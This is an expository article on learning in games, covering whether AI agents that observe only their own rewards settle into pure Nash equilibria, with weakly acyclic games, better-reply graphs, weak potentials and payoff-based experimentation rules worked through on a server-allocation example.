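# Do AI agents that cannot observe each other settle into stable joint behaviour? Weakly acyclic games as a test

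## What does it mean for agents that cannot observe each other to settle?

Learning in games is the part of game theory that studies how people, firms or computer programs that face the same situation repeatedly adjust what they do according to what they earned. A central question, open in many cases since the 1950s, is whether such learners settle into stable behaviour or keep reacting to one another indefinitely. The question now arises for AI agents too, because agents from several companies can work in one environment without being designed to take account of each other.

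Suppose three companies each run an agent that sends computing jobs to one of two servers. Every minute, each agent picks a server and then sees the delay on its own job, but not the other agents' choices or delays. Each agent using a server adds to the delay of every job there, by 10 milliseconds on the fast server and 20 on the slow one.

| Agents on the fast server | Delay for each agent there | Delay for each agent on the slow server |
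|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 ms | (empty) |
| 2 | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| 1 | 10 ms | 40 ms |
| 0 | (empty) | 60 ms |

This is a game in the technical sense, meaning that it has a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a reward for each agent under every combination of actions. Here the reward is the negative of the delay. A joint behaviour, which economists usually call a "strategy profile", is a combination of actions, one per agent. With three agents each choosing between two servers, there are eight joint behaviours.

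Suppose all three agents start on the fast server, where each waits 30 ms. If one moves to the slow server and the others stay, it waits only 20 ms. This move is a better reply, meaning a change by one agent that raises its own reward while the others stay put. A best reply is the change that raises the agent's reward the most. With two servers, the better reply is also the best reply, but with a third, an agent might find a better reply that is not the best one.

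After that single move every agent waits 20 ms, and nobody gains by moving alone. An agent leaving the fast server would wait 40 ms, and the agent on the slow server would wait 30 ms if it moved back. A joint behaviour in which nobody randomises and no agent gains by changing alone is called a pure Nash equilibrium, or pure equilibrium. In symbols, $r_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge r_i(b, a_{-i})$ for every agent $i$ and every other action $b$ open to it, where $a_i$ is agent $i$'s action, $a_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions and $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward. The server game has three pure equilibria, one for each agent that could end up on the slow server.

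A stable outcome can still be bad. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, use a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two agents choose between A and B. Both earn 0.5 if both choose A, and both earn 0.2 if both choose B. If they differ, the agent that chose B earns 0.8 and the other gets nothing. Each agent earns more by choosing B whatever the other does, so the only pure equilibrium is for both to choose B and earn 0.2 each.

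Some games have no pure equilibrium at all. The textbook case is matching pennies, in which two agents each show heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, wins a penny if the coins agree, and the other, the mismatcher, wins it if they differ. The matcher's reward comes first in each cell:

| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
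| Matcher shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

When both play heads, the mismatcher gains by switching to tails. The matcher then gains by switching to tails too, the mismatcher switches back to heads, and the matcher follows, so both are playing heads again. At each of the four joint behaviours, one player loses and would gain by switching.

Matching pennies does have a mixed equilibrium, in which the agents randomise. If the mismatcher shows heads with probability $q$, the matcher earns $2q-1$ on average from heads and $1-2q$ from tails. These are equal only at $q = 1/2$, and the same calculation works with the roles reversed, so at the equilibrium both agents toss fair coins. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium, pure or mixed. Mixed equilibria are hard to learn, however, and Toonsi and Shamma (2025) point to the reason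 in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*. When an equilibrium mixes all of an agent's actions, every action earns the agent the same average reward, so its own rewards give it no motive to keep to the exact probabilities that make its opponent indifferent.

### What each agent can see

How hard an equilibrium is to learn depends heavily on what the agents know. If every agent knows the others' actions and rewards, learning one is nearly trivial. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, give the example of games with a single equilibrium, where each agent could calculate that equilibrium and move steadily towards it. This works from any starting point, but the calculation requires everyone's rewards. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, object that if such rules are allowed, one can tailor a rule to each game,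 which leaves little more than a theory of which equilibrium to pick.

Agents that don't know each other's rewards have to use what Hart and Mas-Colell named an uncoupled rule, under which an agent's adjustments may depend on the others' behaviour and on its own rewards, but not on the others' rewards. The restriction is natural because, as Hart and Mas-Colell remark, it is much easier to observe what other players do than why they do it. In the server case, uncoupled agents would have a public log of who used which server, but wouldn't know whether the rival companies care about delay, price or something else.

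The three agents described above have no such log. They need a completely uncoupled rule, one that uses nothing except the agent's own past actions and its own past rewards. Shah and Marden write it as a function,

$$p_i(t) = F_i\big(\{a_i(\tau),\, r_i(a(\tau))\}_{\tau=1}^{t-1}\big),$$

where $p_i(t)$ is the set of probabilities with which agent $i$ chooses its action at time $t$, and $a(\tau)$ is the joint behaviour at the earlier time $\tau$, of which the agent sees only its own part. Their practical example is a wind farm. Each turbine slows the wind that reaches the turbines behind it, engineers lack an accurate model of how all these effects combine, and a turbine with local instruments observes only its own setting and its own power. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, compares the agent's position to facing a black box. It does not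 know how many others are playing. It does not even know its own reward function, only the particular rewards that it has happened to receive.

Foster and Young had called such rules "radically uncoupled", and the subtitle of their paper describes learning "without knowing you have an opponent". The term "oblivious" comes from Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*. Each of their learners observes its own decisions, its own costs and a state, which is a changing condition of the environment such as the length of a queue. It knows nothing about the other learners, "not even the existence" of them, so it treats its problem as if it were alone. In a game without a state, "oblivious" and "completely uncoupled" mean the same thing. The mathematical results assume that agents know this little, but whether deployed AI agents do is an empirical question.

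Uncoupled rules also differ in what an agent must know about the actions it did not take. Some require it to know what every action would have earned in the last round. Toonsi and Shamma call this list the payoff vector and distinguish it from the bandit setting, where an agent sees only the reward of the action it took. A status page showing the current load on both servers would give the three agents something close to a payoff vector. Without it, an agent on the fast server can learn about the slow one only by switching to it, and if the trial goes badly, its job runs slowly.

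### Learning while the others learn

A single agent in a fixed environment can learn a lot by trial and error. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent estimates the long-run cost of each action in each state and corrects its estimates slightly after every step. Arslan and Yüksel note that if the other agents hold their behaviour constant, a learning agent's estimates converge to the right values, provided that it keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate.

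That argument fails when all the agents learn at once. Each agent's environment includes the behaviour of the others, which changes as they learn, so the environment is non-stationary and the agent's evidence goes out of date. Young (2009), in *Learning by trial and error*, describes how a choice that was right can become a mistake because another agent changed its behaviour.

In the server case, all three agents start on the fast server and wait 30 ms. Each has previously tried the slow server while the other two stayed on the fast one, and has accurately measured 20 ms. All three act on that measurement in the same minute, move to the slow server and wait 60 ms. An agent that tries the fast server alone now waits 10 ms, so all three go back and wait 30 ms again. They can repeat this cycle for as long as they move together, although if only one had moved at the start, they would have reached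 a pure equilibrium in one step.

Agents that learn simultaneously may oscillate or settle. Arslan and Yüksel cite a game, due to Lloyd Shapley, in which Q-learners oscillate persistently. They also cite a proof that Q-learning converges for two agents in zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proof covers a version of Q-learning in which the agents choose actions with probabilities that vary smoothly with their estimates, so a small change in an estimate changes behaviour only slightly instead of switching an agent from heads to tails. This version converges in matching pennies, which is a zero-sum game, even though better replies cycle there.

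### Three standards for "settled"

"Settle" can refer to convergence results of very different strength. The most demanding standard is that play reaches a pure equilibrium and never leaves it. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that uncoupled agents can meet this standard in any game that has a pure equilibrium, remembering only the last two rounds. Under one such rule, described by Talebi, an agent repeats its action if the last two rounds were identical and that action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Once a pure equilibrium has been played twice in a row, both conditions hold for every agent, so no agent changes its action again.

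Until then the agents search more or less blindly. In the server game, two successive random rounds land on the same pure equilibrium with probability 3/8 × 1/8, or about one in twenty-one, which is tolerable. With twenty agents and two servers there are more than a million joint behaviours, so the chance that a second random round repeats the first is below one in a million. The rule also requires agents to see each other's actions. Babichenko (2012) proved in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* that no completely uncoupled rule can achieve the same certainty across almost all games that have pure equilibria.

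For oblivious agents, a more realistic standard is that play is at equilibrium most of the time. An agent that sees only its own rewards must keep experimenting, because it has no other way to learn whether an untried action has become better, and each experiment can disturb the other agents. Under Young's trial-and-error rule, as Talebi states the result, agents that experiment with a small probability $\varepsilon$ play pure equilibria at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the time. The result requires that the game have a pure equilibrium and, with more than two agents, that every group of agents be able to affect the reward of somebody outside it.

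Foster and Young prove a slightly different result for two agents, which also covers mixed equilibria. With suitable settings, on any sufficiently late round, the probability is at least $1-\varepsilon$ that neither agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its strategy. Neither result rules out departures from equilibrium. Some rules stay near equilibrium most of the time but leave its neighbourhood infinitely often, as Hart and Mas-Colell noted in their 2003 paper. For the three companies, this would mean long calm stretches with an occasional bad minute, which may well be good enough. Shah and Marden raise a more serious worry for agents from different companies, which is that nearly all the existing guarantees require every agent to follow the same learning algorithm.

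The weakest standard concerns only long-run averages, while play itself may go on moving forever. It rests on the idea of regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned over the whole past with one fixed action, given what the others actually did. A no-regret rule drives the average regret per round down to zero. Suppose that all the agents follow such rules, and that an observer counts how often each joint behaviour has occurred. Measured against those frequencies, no agent could have done noticeably better by committing in advance to a single action. A probability distribution $\mu$ over joint behaviours that has this property exactly is a coarse correlated equilibrium:

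$$\sum_{a} \mu(a)\, r_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_{a} \mu(a)\, r_i(b, a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and action } b.$$

A coarse correlated equilibrium is "correlated" because the agents' actions may be correlated in the frequencies without any agent intending it, and "coarse" because each agent's results are compared only with what it would have got by playing the same action every round. A finer test would also check whether an agent would have gained by, say, playing tails on only the rounds when it played heads. Distributions that pass this finer test are correlated equilibria.

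The circle of better replies in matching pennies satisfies the coarse condition exactly. Each of the four joint behaviours takes up a quarter of the rounds. The matcher wins half the rounds, and it would also have won half by showing heads every time. The averages are exactly those of two fair coins, but play follows a loop, so any onlooker could predict the next step. The oscillation between servers fails the condition, because the agents wait 45 ms on average and one that had stayed on the fast server throughout would have averaged 20 ms.

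Talebi reproduces simulations that show the same gap between averages and play. The agents use Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching rule, under which an agent switches to another action with probability proportional to its average regret at not having played that action. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of play approach a correlated equilibrium, but over shorter stretches play is quite unstable and stays away from the equilibrium for long intervals.

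An average of that sort is little help to someone planning server capacity for next week. It would be far more useful if the agents reached a pure equilibrium and stayed there permanently or nearly so. Whether better replies can lead them there depends on the game. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every joint behaviour that is not already a pure equilibrium, some sequence of better replies leads to one. The server game meets this condition, but matching pennies does not because it has no pure equilibrium.

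## What is a weakly acyclic game, and why do better replies end there?

Game theorists often picture a finite game as a network of points and arrows. Each point is a joint behaviour, and an arrow runs from one point to another if one agent's better reply leads from the first to the second. This network is called the better-reply graph. *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (Milchtaich, 2026) calls it the improvement graph, and *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) calls it the preference graph. A point with no arrow leading out is a sink, and the sinks are exactly the pure equilibria.

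The graph of the server game has eight points, twelve arrows and three sinks. The longest route starts with all three agents on the slow server and takes two moves. The graph of matching pennies is a ring of four arrows with no sink.

A better-reply path follows the arrows from point to point. In an acyclic game, no path returns to a point it has left, so every path eventually reaches a point with no outgoing arrows, which is a pure equilibrium. The server game is acyclic. In a game that is only weakly acyclic, at least one path from each point ends at a pure equilibrium, but other paths from the same point may cycle.

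An equivalent definition uses traps. A trap is a set of joint behaviours in which better replies lead from each member to every other, and no better reply leads out. Agents that only make better replies, one at a time, can never leave a trap once they are in it. Every finite game has at least one trap, and a pure equilibrium is a trap with a single member. Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira (2011) point out in *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* that a game is weakly acyclic exactly when all its traps have a single member.

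### A cycle with and without an exit

A game can have an excellent pure equilibrium without being weakly acyclic. In the game below, one agent picks the row and the other picks the column. Each cell lists the row agent's reward first, and $t$ can be any number. The version with $t = 0$ comes from *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues, 2024).

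| | Column agent plays L | Column agent plays C | Column agent plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays T | 9, 9 | $t$, 0 | $t$, 0 |
| Row agent plays M | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row agent plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (T,L), where both agents earn 9. But suppose they start at (M,C). The column agent gains by moving to R, which cuts the row agent's reward to 1. The row agent then gains by moving to B, the column agent by moving back to C, and the row agent by moving back to M, which returns them to (M,C). These four cells, in the lower right corner, are matching pennies with different numbers.

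The column agent will not break this cycle, because L gives it a payoff of 0 against M or B. The row agent can break it by playing T, after which the column agent gains 9 by moving to L. Whether the row agent has an incentive to play T depends on $t$. When its turn comes, at (M,R) or (B,C), its payoff is 1, and it could get 2 by continuing round the cycle.

If $t$ is 1 or less, T is not an improvement, and better replies never leave the four cells. If $t$ is between 1 and 2, T is a better reply but not the best one. An agent that always makes its best reply will then cycle through the four cells forever, while one that sometimes accepts a smaller gain will leave them. If $t$ is above 2, T is also the best reply.

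For $t$ between 1 and 2, suppose the row agent picks evenly between its two better replies, so that it plays T with probability 1/2 each time it has to move. On average, it makes two moves up to and including its first T. Play can still return to the cycle from (T,C) or (T,R), because the row agent could gain by moving back. If a coin toss decides who moves whenever both agents could gain, each turn of the row agent in the cycle leads to the equilibrium (T,L) with probability 1/4. Starting from (M,R), the agents need nine moves on average to reach the equilibrium, five by the row agent and four by the column agent.

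### The ladder from acyclic to weakly acyclic

The distinction between better and best replies gives four classes of game. Milchtaich puts them in order, each property implying the next:

$$\text{acyclic} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{best-reply acyclic} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{weakly acyclic under best replies} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{weakly acyclic under better replies}.$$

Every best reply that raises an agent's reward is also a better reply, so if better replies cannot cycle, best replies cannot either. If best replies cannot cycle, every best-reply path ends at an equilibrium, so at least one does. Any best-reply path to an equilibrium is also a better-reply path to it, so the last class is the largest.

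No two of these classes are the same, and the 3×3 game moves through most of the hierarchy as $t$ increases. It is never acyclic, because the four-cell cycle of better replies exists for every value of $t$.

| Value of $t$ | Better replies | Best replies | Narrowest class the game belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | cannot escape | cannot escape | none of the four |
| between 1 and 2 | may escape | cannot escape | weakly acyclic under better replies |
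| exactly 2 | may escape | may escape | weakly acyclic under best replies |
| above 2 | may escape | always escape | best-reply acyclic |

Arslan and Yüksel agree that the better-reply class strictly contains the best-reply class. Biggar and Shames state the reverse, but their own example contradicts this, since it is a game in which better replies can escape a four-step cycle and best replies cannot. The mistake is easy to make because some authors use "weakly acyclic" for the best-reply version and others, including Fabrikant and colleagues, use it for the wider one. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) find that among games with many agents and a pure equilibrium, acyclic games are very rare and weakly acyclic games are very common.

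In some games, leaving a cycle depends on which agent moves next rather than on which reply an agent picks. Fabrikant and colleagues give an example with three network nodes that each send traffic to a destination, either directly or through a neighbour. Node 1 most prefers the route through 3 and then 2, followed by its direct link, and then the route through 3 alone. Node 2 has the same order of preference for routes through 1 and then 3, as does node 3 for routes through 2 and then 1. In the only equilibrium, all three nodes send traffic directly.

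Suppose nodes 1 and 2 send directly and node 3 sends through node 2. Nodes 1 and 3 can each switch to a route they prefer. If node 3 moves first, it switches to its direct link and the network reaches equilibrium. If node 1 moves first, it gets its favourite route, through 3 and 2, but loses it when node 3 switches to its direct link. Node 2 can then switch to try for its own favourite route, and further switches can take the network through six configurations back to the start. In three of the six, either of two nodes can move next, and one of those two choices ends the cycle. If a fair coin decided which node moved, the network would settle quickly.

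Apt and Simon (2012), in *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games*, study this effect using a scheduler, a rule that picks which dissatisfied agent moves next. In some weakly acyclic games, a good scheduler guarantees that play reaches an equilibrium whichever better replies the agents choose. No scheduler helps in the 3×3 game with $t$ between 1 and 2, because only one agent wants to move at each step of the cycle. Apt and Simon prove that if some scheduler gives this guarantee in a two-agent game, the game has no cycles of best replies.

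### What Young wanted the condition for

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, introduced weak acyclicity to explain how a population can arrive at a convention without common knowledge and with only a little rationality. In this model, called adaptive play, players have finite memory. As Bokrantz (2010) summarises it in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, new players are drawn from large populations each round, one for each role in the game. Each player samples $k$ of the last $m$ rounds at random and makes a best reply to the mix of actions in that sample.

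Suppose that players chose the same pure equilibrium in each of the last $m$ rounds, and that every player would strictly lose by deviating from it. Then every possible sample contains only that equilibrium, and every player repeats it forever. Young calls this a convention. But players may not find such an equilibrium even if one exists, and Young constructed a two-player game with a cycle of twelve best replies in which adaptive play can fail to converge. Young ruled such games out by assuming weak acyclicity in its best-reply form. Under this assumption, and with samples that are small enough relative to the memory, adaptive play reaches a convention with probability one.

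The samples have to be incomplete so that players who have been making the same choice can start to choose differently, which also matters for the three server agents. Bokrantz describes two players who each either yield or refuse. If both do the same, both get nothing. If they differ, the one who yields gets 1 and the other gets $\sqrt{2}$. If both see the entire record and have always done the same thing, they have identical evidence and identical best replies, so they do the same thing again, forever. (The irrational number prevents ties, which could let them choose differently.) With partial samples, one player may see different rounds from the other and yield while the other refuses, which breaks the symmetry.

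Young also allowed players to make occasional mistakes, so no convention is permanent. Over the long run, players typically spend almost all their time at one convention, which need not be the best one. Suppose two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter earns 0 and the other earns 3. Stag is the best reply only if the other side hunted stag in more than two thirds of the sample. Fewer mistakes are therefore enough to upset the stag convention than the hare convention, and when mistakes are rare enough, the hunters nearly always hunt hare.

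### Why randomised better replies reach an equilibrium

Later versions drop the sampling and let agents respond to what the others are doing now. To prevent them from all moving together, these versions use inertia, a fixed chance that an agent keeps its present action even when it could do better. Arslan and Yüksel describe such a process for best replies, taken from later work by Young, and note that it also works for better replies. In the better-reply version, an agent with no better reply keeps its action. Any other agent keeps its action with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise picks one of its better replies at random. All agents do this independently in every round, so several may move at once.

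In a weakly acyclic game, this process reaches a pure equilibrium with probability one. To prove this, we choose a shortest better-reply path from each joint behaviour to an equilibrium, and let $L$ be the length of the longest of these paths. In the server game, $L$ is 2. In the 3×3 game with $t$ between 1 and 2, $L$ is 3, and one path of that length goes from (M,C) through (M,R) and (T,R) to (T,L).

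Next, find the least probability that the agents take the next step of the chosen path. This requires one particular agent to make one particular better reply while everyone else stays put. Say that there are $n$ agents with at most $k$ actions each. The right agent moves with probability $1-\lambda$ and picks the right action with probability at least $1/(k-1)$, since it has at most $k-1$ alternatives. Each of the other $n-1$ agents stays put with probability at least $\lambda$. The choices are independent, so the probability of the whole step is at least

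$$q = \frac{\lambda^{\,n-1}(1-\lambda)}{k-1}.$$

The agents then follow the whole path with probability at least $p = q^L > 0$. If the path is shorter than $L$ steps, they reach the equilibrium early and stay there, because no agent has a better reply at an equilibrium. So from any starting point, the agents are at an equilibrium $L$ rounds later with probability at least $p$.

If they miss it, they are at some other joint behaviour, and the same bound applies to the next $L$ rounds from there. The probability that they have still not reached an equilibrium after $m$ rounds of $L$ steps each is therefore at most

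$$(1-p)^m,$$

which tends to zero as $m$ grows. The cycles do no lasting harm: however often play goes round one, it has a fresh chance of leaving each time, and that chance never falls below $p$. The expected wait is at most $L/p$ steps.

This bound is usually much longer than the average time to reach an equilibrium. For the three server agents with $\lambda = 1/2$, $q$ is 1/8, $p$ is 1/64 and the bound is 128 minutes. The exact average from the all-fast start is 2.4 minutes, because many combinations of moves lead to an equilibrium and the proof follows only one. With twenty agents and two servers, $\lambda = 1/2$ makes $q$ about one in a million, since nineteen agents have to stay put by chance. Raising $\lambda$ to 19/20 increases $q$ to about 1/53, so larger groups need more inertia.

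The bound also depends on $L$, which varies with the game. Apt and Simon study agents arranged in a ring, where each agent earns 1 for matching its predecessor's committed choice, 0 for staying uncommitted and −1 otherwise. From any start, some better-reply path ends within $n$ moves. No such limit holds for weakly acyclic games in general, and Johnston and colleagues caution that their results on the shape of the graph do not cover how long convergence takes.

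The proof also requires each agent to know which of its actions would be better replies to what the others are doing now, and oblivious agents do not know this. Young (2016), in *Strategic Learning*, makes the same reservation about a version in which one agent moves at a time. That version converges with probability one, but it assumes that each agent knows the others' actions. Whether agents can converge using only their own rewards is a separate problem.

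### Is the condition also necessary?

If one agent moves at a time and makes only better replies, weak acyclicity is necessary to guarantee that the agents reach a pure equilibrium from every starting point. A game that is not weakly acyclic has some joint behaviour from which no better-reply path reaches a pure equilibrium. Agents that start there can only follow better-reply paths, so they keep changing their actions forever, whatever random choices they make. This happens in the 3×3 game with $t = 0$ from any of the four cells in the cycle, although another joint behaviour would give both agents a payoff of 9. The same agents may well reach that joint behaviour from other starting points.

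When several agents can move at once, the process can also settle in some games that fail the one-mover definition of weak acyclicity. Arslan and Yüksel construct a game with three agents, who have three, three and two actions. In this game, better replies by one agent at a time cannot reach the equilibrium from six of the eighteen joint behaviours. From one of these six, the second and third agents can each do better by moving alone. If both move in the same round, they reach a joint behaviour that neither move alone would produce, and a single move by the first agent then reaches the equilibrium. Inertia allows such simultaneous moves, so the process settles in this game. The exact condition for the inertial process to settle therefore allows paths on which several agents change at once. Yongacoglu and colleagues use this broader definition when they call weakly acyclic games the largest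 class in which the process is certain to converge.

Letting agents move simultaneously does not help in the 3×3 game with $t = 0$, because only one agent wants to move at each of the four cells. It would help if the row agent, when dissatisfied, sometimes tried an action that does not improve its reward. Rules that allow this work in more games, but agents following them no longer move only when they gain.

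### Weak potentials

If a numerical function of the joint behaviour rises with every better reply, better replies cannot cycle. Such a function is called a potential in the broad sense. Milchtaich, building on earlier theorems by Dov Monderer, Lloyd Shapley and Nikolai Kukushkin, proves that a finite game has one exactly when it is acyclic. The corresponding function for weak acyclicity is a weak potential. At every joint behaviour that is not an equilibrium, at least one better reply must raise it, but others may lower it.

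Any weakly acyclic game has a weak potential, namely minus the number of better replies on the shortest path to an equilibrium:

$$P(a) = -\min\{\text{length of a better-reply path from } a \text{ to a pure equilibrium}\}.$$

The first step of a shortest path always brings the agents one step closer, so it raises $P$ by 1. Conversely, if a game has a weak potential, the agents can keep choosing replies that raise it. They can never return to an earlier point while doing so, and the number of points is finite, so they must end at an equilibrium. For the 3×3 game with $t$ between 1 and 2, the values are:

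| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| M | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| B | −1 | −2 | −3 |

At (M,R) the row agent can move to T, which raises $P$ from −2 to −1, or to B, which lowers it to −3. B earns the agent more, so an agent that picks the option with the largest gain moves away from the equilibrium.

The formula proves that a weak potential exists, but evaluating it requires already knowing the paths. When the full reward table is available, the traps are easy to find because the time required grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, as Biggar and Shames note. But the number of points in the graph at least doubles with every agent added. Using a compact description of a large game doesn't generally make the problem easier, because deciding weak acyclicity from one can be PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory.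 That result, by Vahab Mirrokni and Alexander Skopalik, led Fabrikant and colleagues to look for features of a game that guarantee weak acyclicity.

### Games that are certain to qualify

The best-known guarantee that better replies end is an exact potential, a single function that changes by exactly the amount the moving agent gains or loses. A game that has one is called a potential game. To find one for the server game, we number the agents on each server 1, 2, 3, assign the $j$-th agent $10j$ on the fast server or $20j$ on the slow one, and add up these values. The total is 60 with all three agents on the fast server, 50 with two there, 70 with one and 120 with none. When an agent leaves the fast server with all three on it, its delay falls from 30 to 20 ms and the total falls from 60 to 50. Every other move also changes the total by the change in the moving agent's delay, so minus the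 total is an exact potential, and it is highest at the three equilibria.

Young lists driving routes and packet routing among the applications of such learning models, and congestion games among the examples of potential games. The server game is a congestion game. Games in which all agents share one reward are also potential games, because the shared reward is the potential.

Agents from different companies may dislike crowding to different degrees, in which case the game may have no exact potential. Milchtaich showed in 1996 that congestion games are still weakly acyclic if each agent picks one resource and never earns more when that resource becomes more crowded. Such games need not be acyclic, however. Apt and Simon discuss one with two agents and three resources that has two pure equilibria and a cycle of six better replies.

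Kukushkin, and Apt and Simon, proved that a game is also weakly acyclic under best replies if agents can rule out actions by reasoning until only equilibria remain. In each round, agents delete every action that is not a best reply to anything the others might still do. This may leave other actions that are no longer best replies to anything, which they delete in the next round. Dominance-solvable games are a special case in which agents delete only actions that always earn less than some alternative, until one joint behaviour remains.

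Milchtaich's proof uses a weak potential. The height of an action is the number of rounds of deletion it survives, and the height of a joint behaviour is the average height of its actions. Away from equilibrium, some agent's action has the lowest height, $h$. The other agents' actions all survived at least $h$ rounds, and this agent's action was deleted in the next round because it was not a best reply to any combination of such actions. The agent therefore has a best reply that survives longer, and switching to it raises the average.

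In the 3×3 game with $t$ above 2, the first round of deletion removes M and B, and the second removes C and R. The height is 1/2 at (M,R), 3/2 at (T,R) and 2 at the equilibrium. Apt and Simon give a larger example, the beauty contest, in which more than two players each name a whole number from 1 to 100 and those closest to two thirds of the average share a prize. Repeated deletion removes the high numbers until everyone names 1.

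Fabrikant and colleagues found a different kind of guarantee, based on subgames, which are the smaller games left after removing some of the agents' actions. If every subgame has exactly one pure equilibrium, the game is weakly acyclic under best replies. They argue by induction, assuming the claim holds for all smaller games. Suppose no best-reply path from some joint behaviour $s$ reaches the game's pure equilibrium $e$. The actions that agents use anywhere on these paths form a subgame.

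If $e$ lies in this subgame, some agent with more than one action plays its part of $e$ at some point along the way. With that agent's action fixed, the others face a smaller game in which, by assumption, their best replies lead to $e$, a contradiction. If $e$ lies outside, the subgame is a smaller game with its own single equilibrium, and best replies from $s$ reach it. But this point is not an equilibrium of the full game, so some agent has a best reply that improves on it. That action must be one of those already collected, so the point was not an equilibrium of the subgame either, which is again a contradiction.

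The argument fails if subgames may have several equilibria. Satoru Takahashi and Tetsuo Yamamori had shown that a two-agent game is weakly acyclic if every subgame has at least one equilibrium, but this condition is not enough for three agents. Fabrikant and colleagues build a game with three agents and three actions each, in which everyone earns 5 at the equilibrium. They add a cycle in which rewards are always 4 or 5, and they set all other rewards to 2 or less. No agent in the cycle gains by moving to the low rewards, and reaching the equilibrium takes at least two simultaneous changes, so better replies never leave the cycle. Yet removing any action breaks the cycle, and the point where it breaks becomes an equilibrium of the subgame.

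Finally, a game is weakly acyclic under best replies if the agents act in turn and each sees everything that has happened so far. Kukushkin proved this in 2002 for these games, which are called games with perfect information. They are generally not acyclic, because an action in such a game is a complete plan, including what to do in situations that do not arise. Suppose a customer chooses between shops A and B, and one owner runs both and always earns more by charging a high price. If the owner plans a high price at A and a low price at B, the customer goes to B. The owner then gains by raising the price at B, and can lower the price at A in the same move without losing money, because A has no customers. The customer then gains by switching to A, and the two can repeat this cycle forever. Milchtaich explains that the cycles disappear if agents change their plans only where the change affects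 their reward. The owner would then keep the price at A high while raising the price at B, and the customer would have no reason to switch.

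## Can agents settle when each sees only its own reward?

The convergence proof for better replies assumes that each agent knows which changes would raise its reward. An oblivious agent can learn this only by trying other actions, and it may misread a trial if another agent changes its behaviour at the same time. Marden, Young and colleagues (2009) address this in *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* by having each agent normally play a baseline action and experiment only with a small probability $\varepsilon$. When one agent experiments, the others are then very likely to be playing their baseline actions.

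### Finding better replies by experiment

Under a rule called simple experimentation, each agent remembers a baseline action and a baseline reward. In every round it plays the baseline action with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise picks one of its actions at random. It then updates its memory:

- If it tried a different action and earned more than its baseline reward, that action and that reward become its new baseline.
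- If it tried a different action and earned no more, it keeps its old baseline action and reward.
- If it played its baseline action, it keeps the action and replaces the baseline reward with what it has just earned.

Marden and colleagues prove that the rule works in any weakly acyclic game if all agents follow it and see their rewards without noise. For any probability $p$ below 1, a small enough $\varepsilon$ ensures that the agents are at a pure equilibrium with probability at least $p$ in every sufficiently late round.

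The proof counts the experiments needed to get from one joint behaviour to another. Away from equilibrium, the next step of a better-reply path needs only one experiment, in which the right agent tries the right action, earns more and adopts it. The chance of this in any round is proportional to $\varepsilon$. At an equilibrium, an agent that experiments alone gains nothing and returns to its previous action. The agents leave only if two experiments coincide or follow each other closely, and the chance of that is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, they therefore return to equilibrium much faster than they leave it.

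In the server game, suppose agents A and B are on the fast server and C is on the slow one, so that all three wait 20 ms. A tries the slow server, waits 40 ms and goes back. But C also waited 40 ms in that minute and recorded it as its baseline. If C experiments in the next minute, it joins A and B on the fast server and waits 30 ms. That looks like an improvement, so C stays. All three then stay on the fast server until one tries the slow server alone.

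With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, each agent tries the other server about once every 200 minutes, because half of its random picks land on its baseline action. An accident like C's happens about once every two weeks, and the agents take 67 minutes on average to recover. They are at equilibrium in about 98% of all minutes, and most of the other minutes are single failed experiments. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, almost four years pass between accidents, but recovery takes eleven hours.

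The rule also gets agents out of cycles. In the 3×3 game with $t$ between 1 and 2, agents starting at (M,R) need nine better replies on average to reach the equilibrium. Finding those replies by experiment takes about $18/\varepsilon$ rounds, or 1,800 rounds when $\varepsilon$ is 1%.

Whether agents keep overwriting their baseline rewards affects where they settle. Under another of the paper's rules, safe experimentation, an agent compares each reward with the highest it has ever received. This works well if all agents share one reward. They eventually find the best joint behaviour by chance, and after that no baseline changes, so in each round they play a best equilibrium with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Simple experimentation doesn't guarantee the best equilibrium. But safe experimentation fails in the server game. Each agent will eventually be alone on the fast server, wait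 10 ms, and never see a better result. All three then keep the fast server as their baseline forever and wait 30 ms, although any one of them would gain by leaving.

### When rewards are noisy

If rewards are noisy, one lucky reading can make a worse action look better. Under the third rule, sample experimentation, agents therefore compare average rewards over exploration phases of $m$ rounds. In each round of a phase, an agent experiments with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise plays its baseline action. At the end of the phase, it computes each action's average reward and lists the actions whose average beat the baseline's by at least a tolerance $\delta$. If there are any, it keeps its baseline with a fixed probability, called the inertia, and otherwise picks a new baseline from the list at random.

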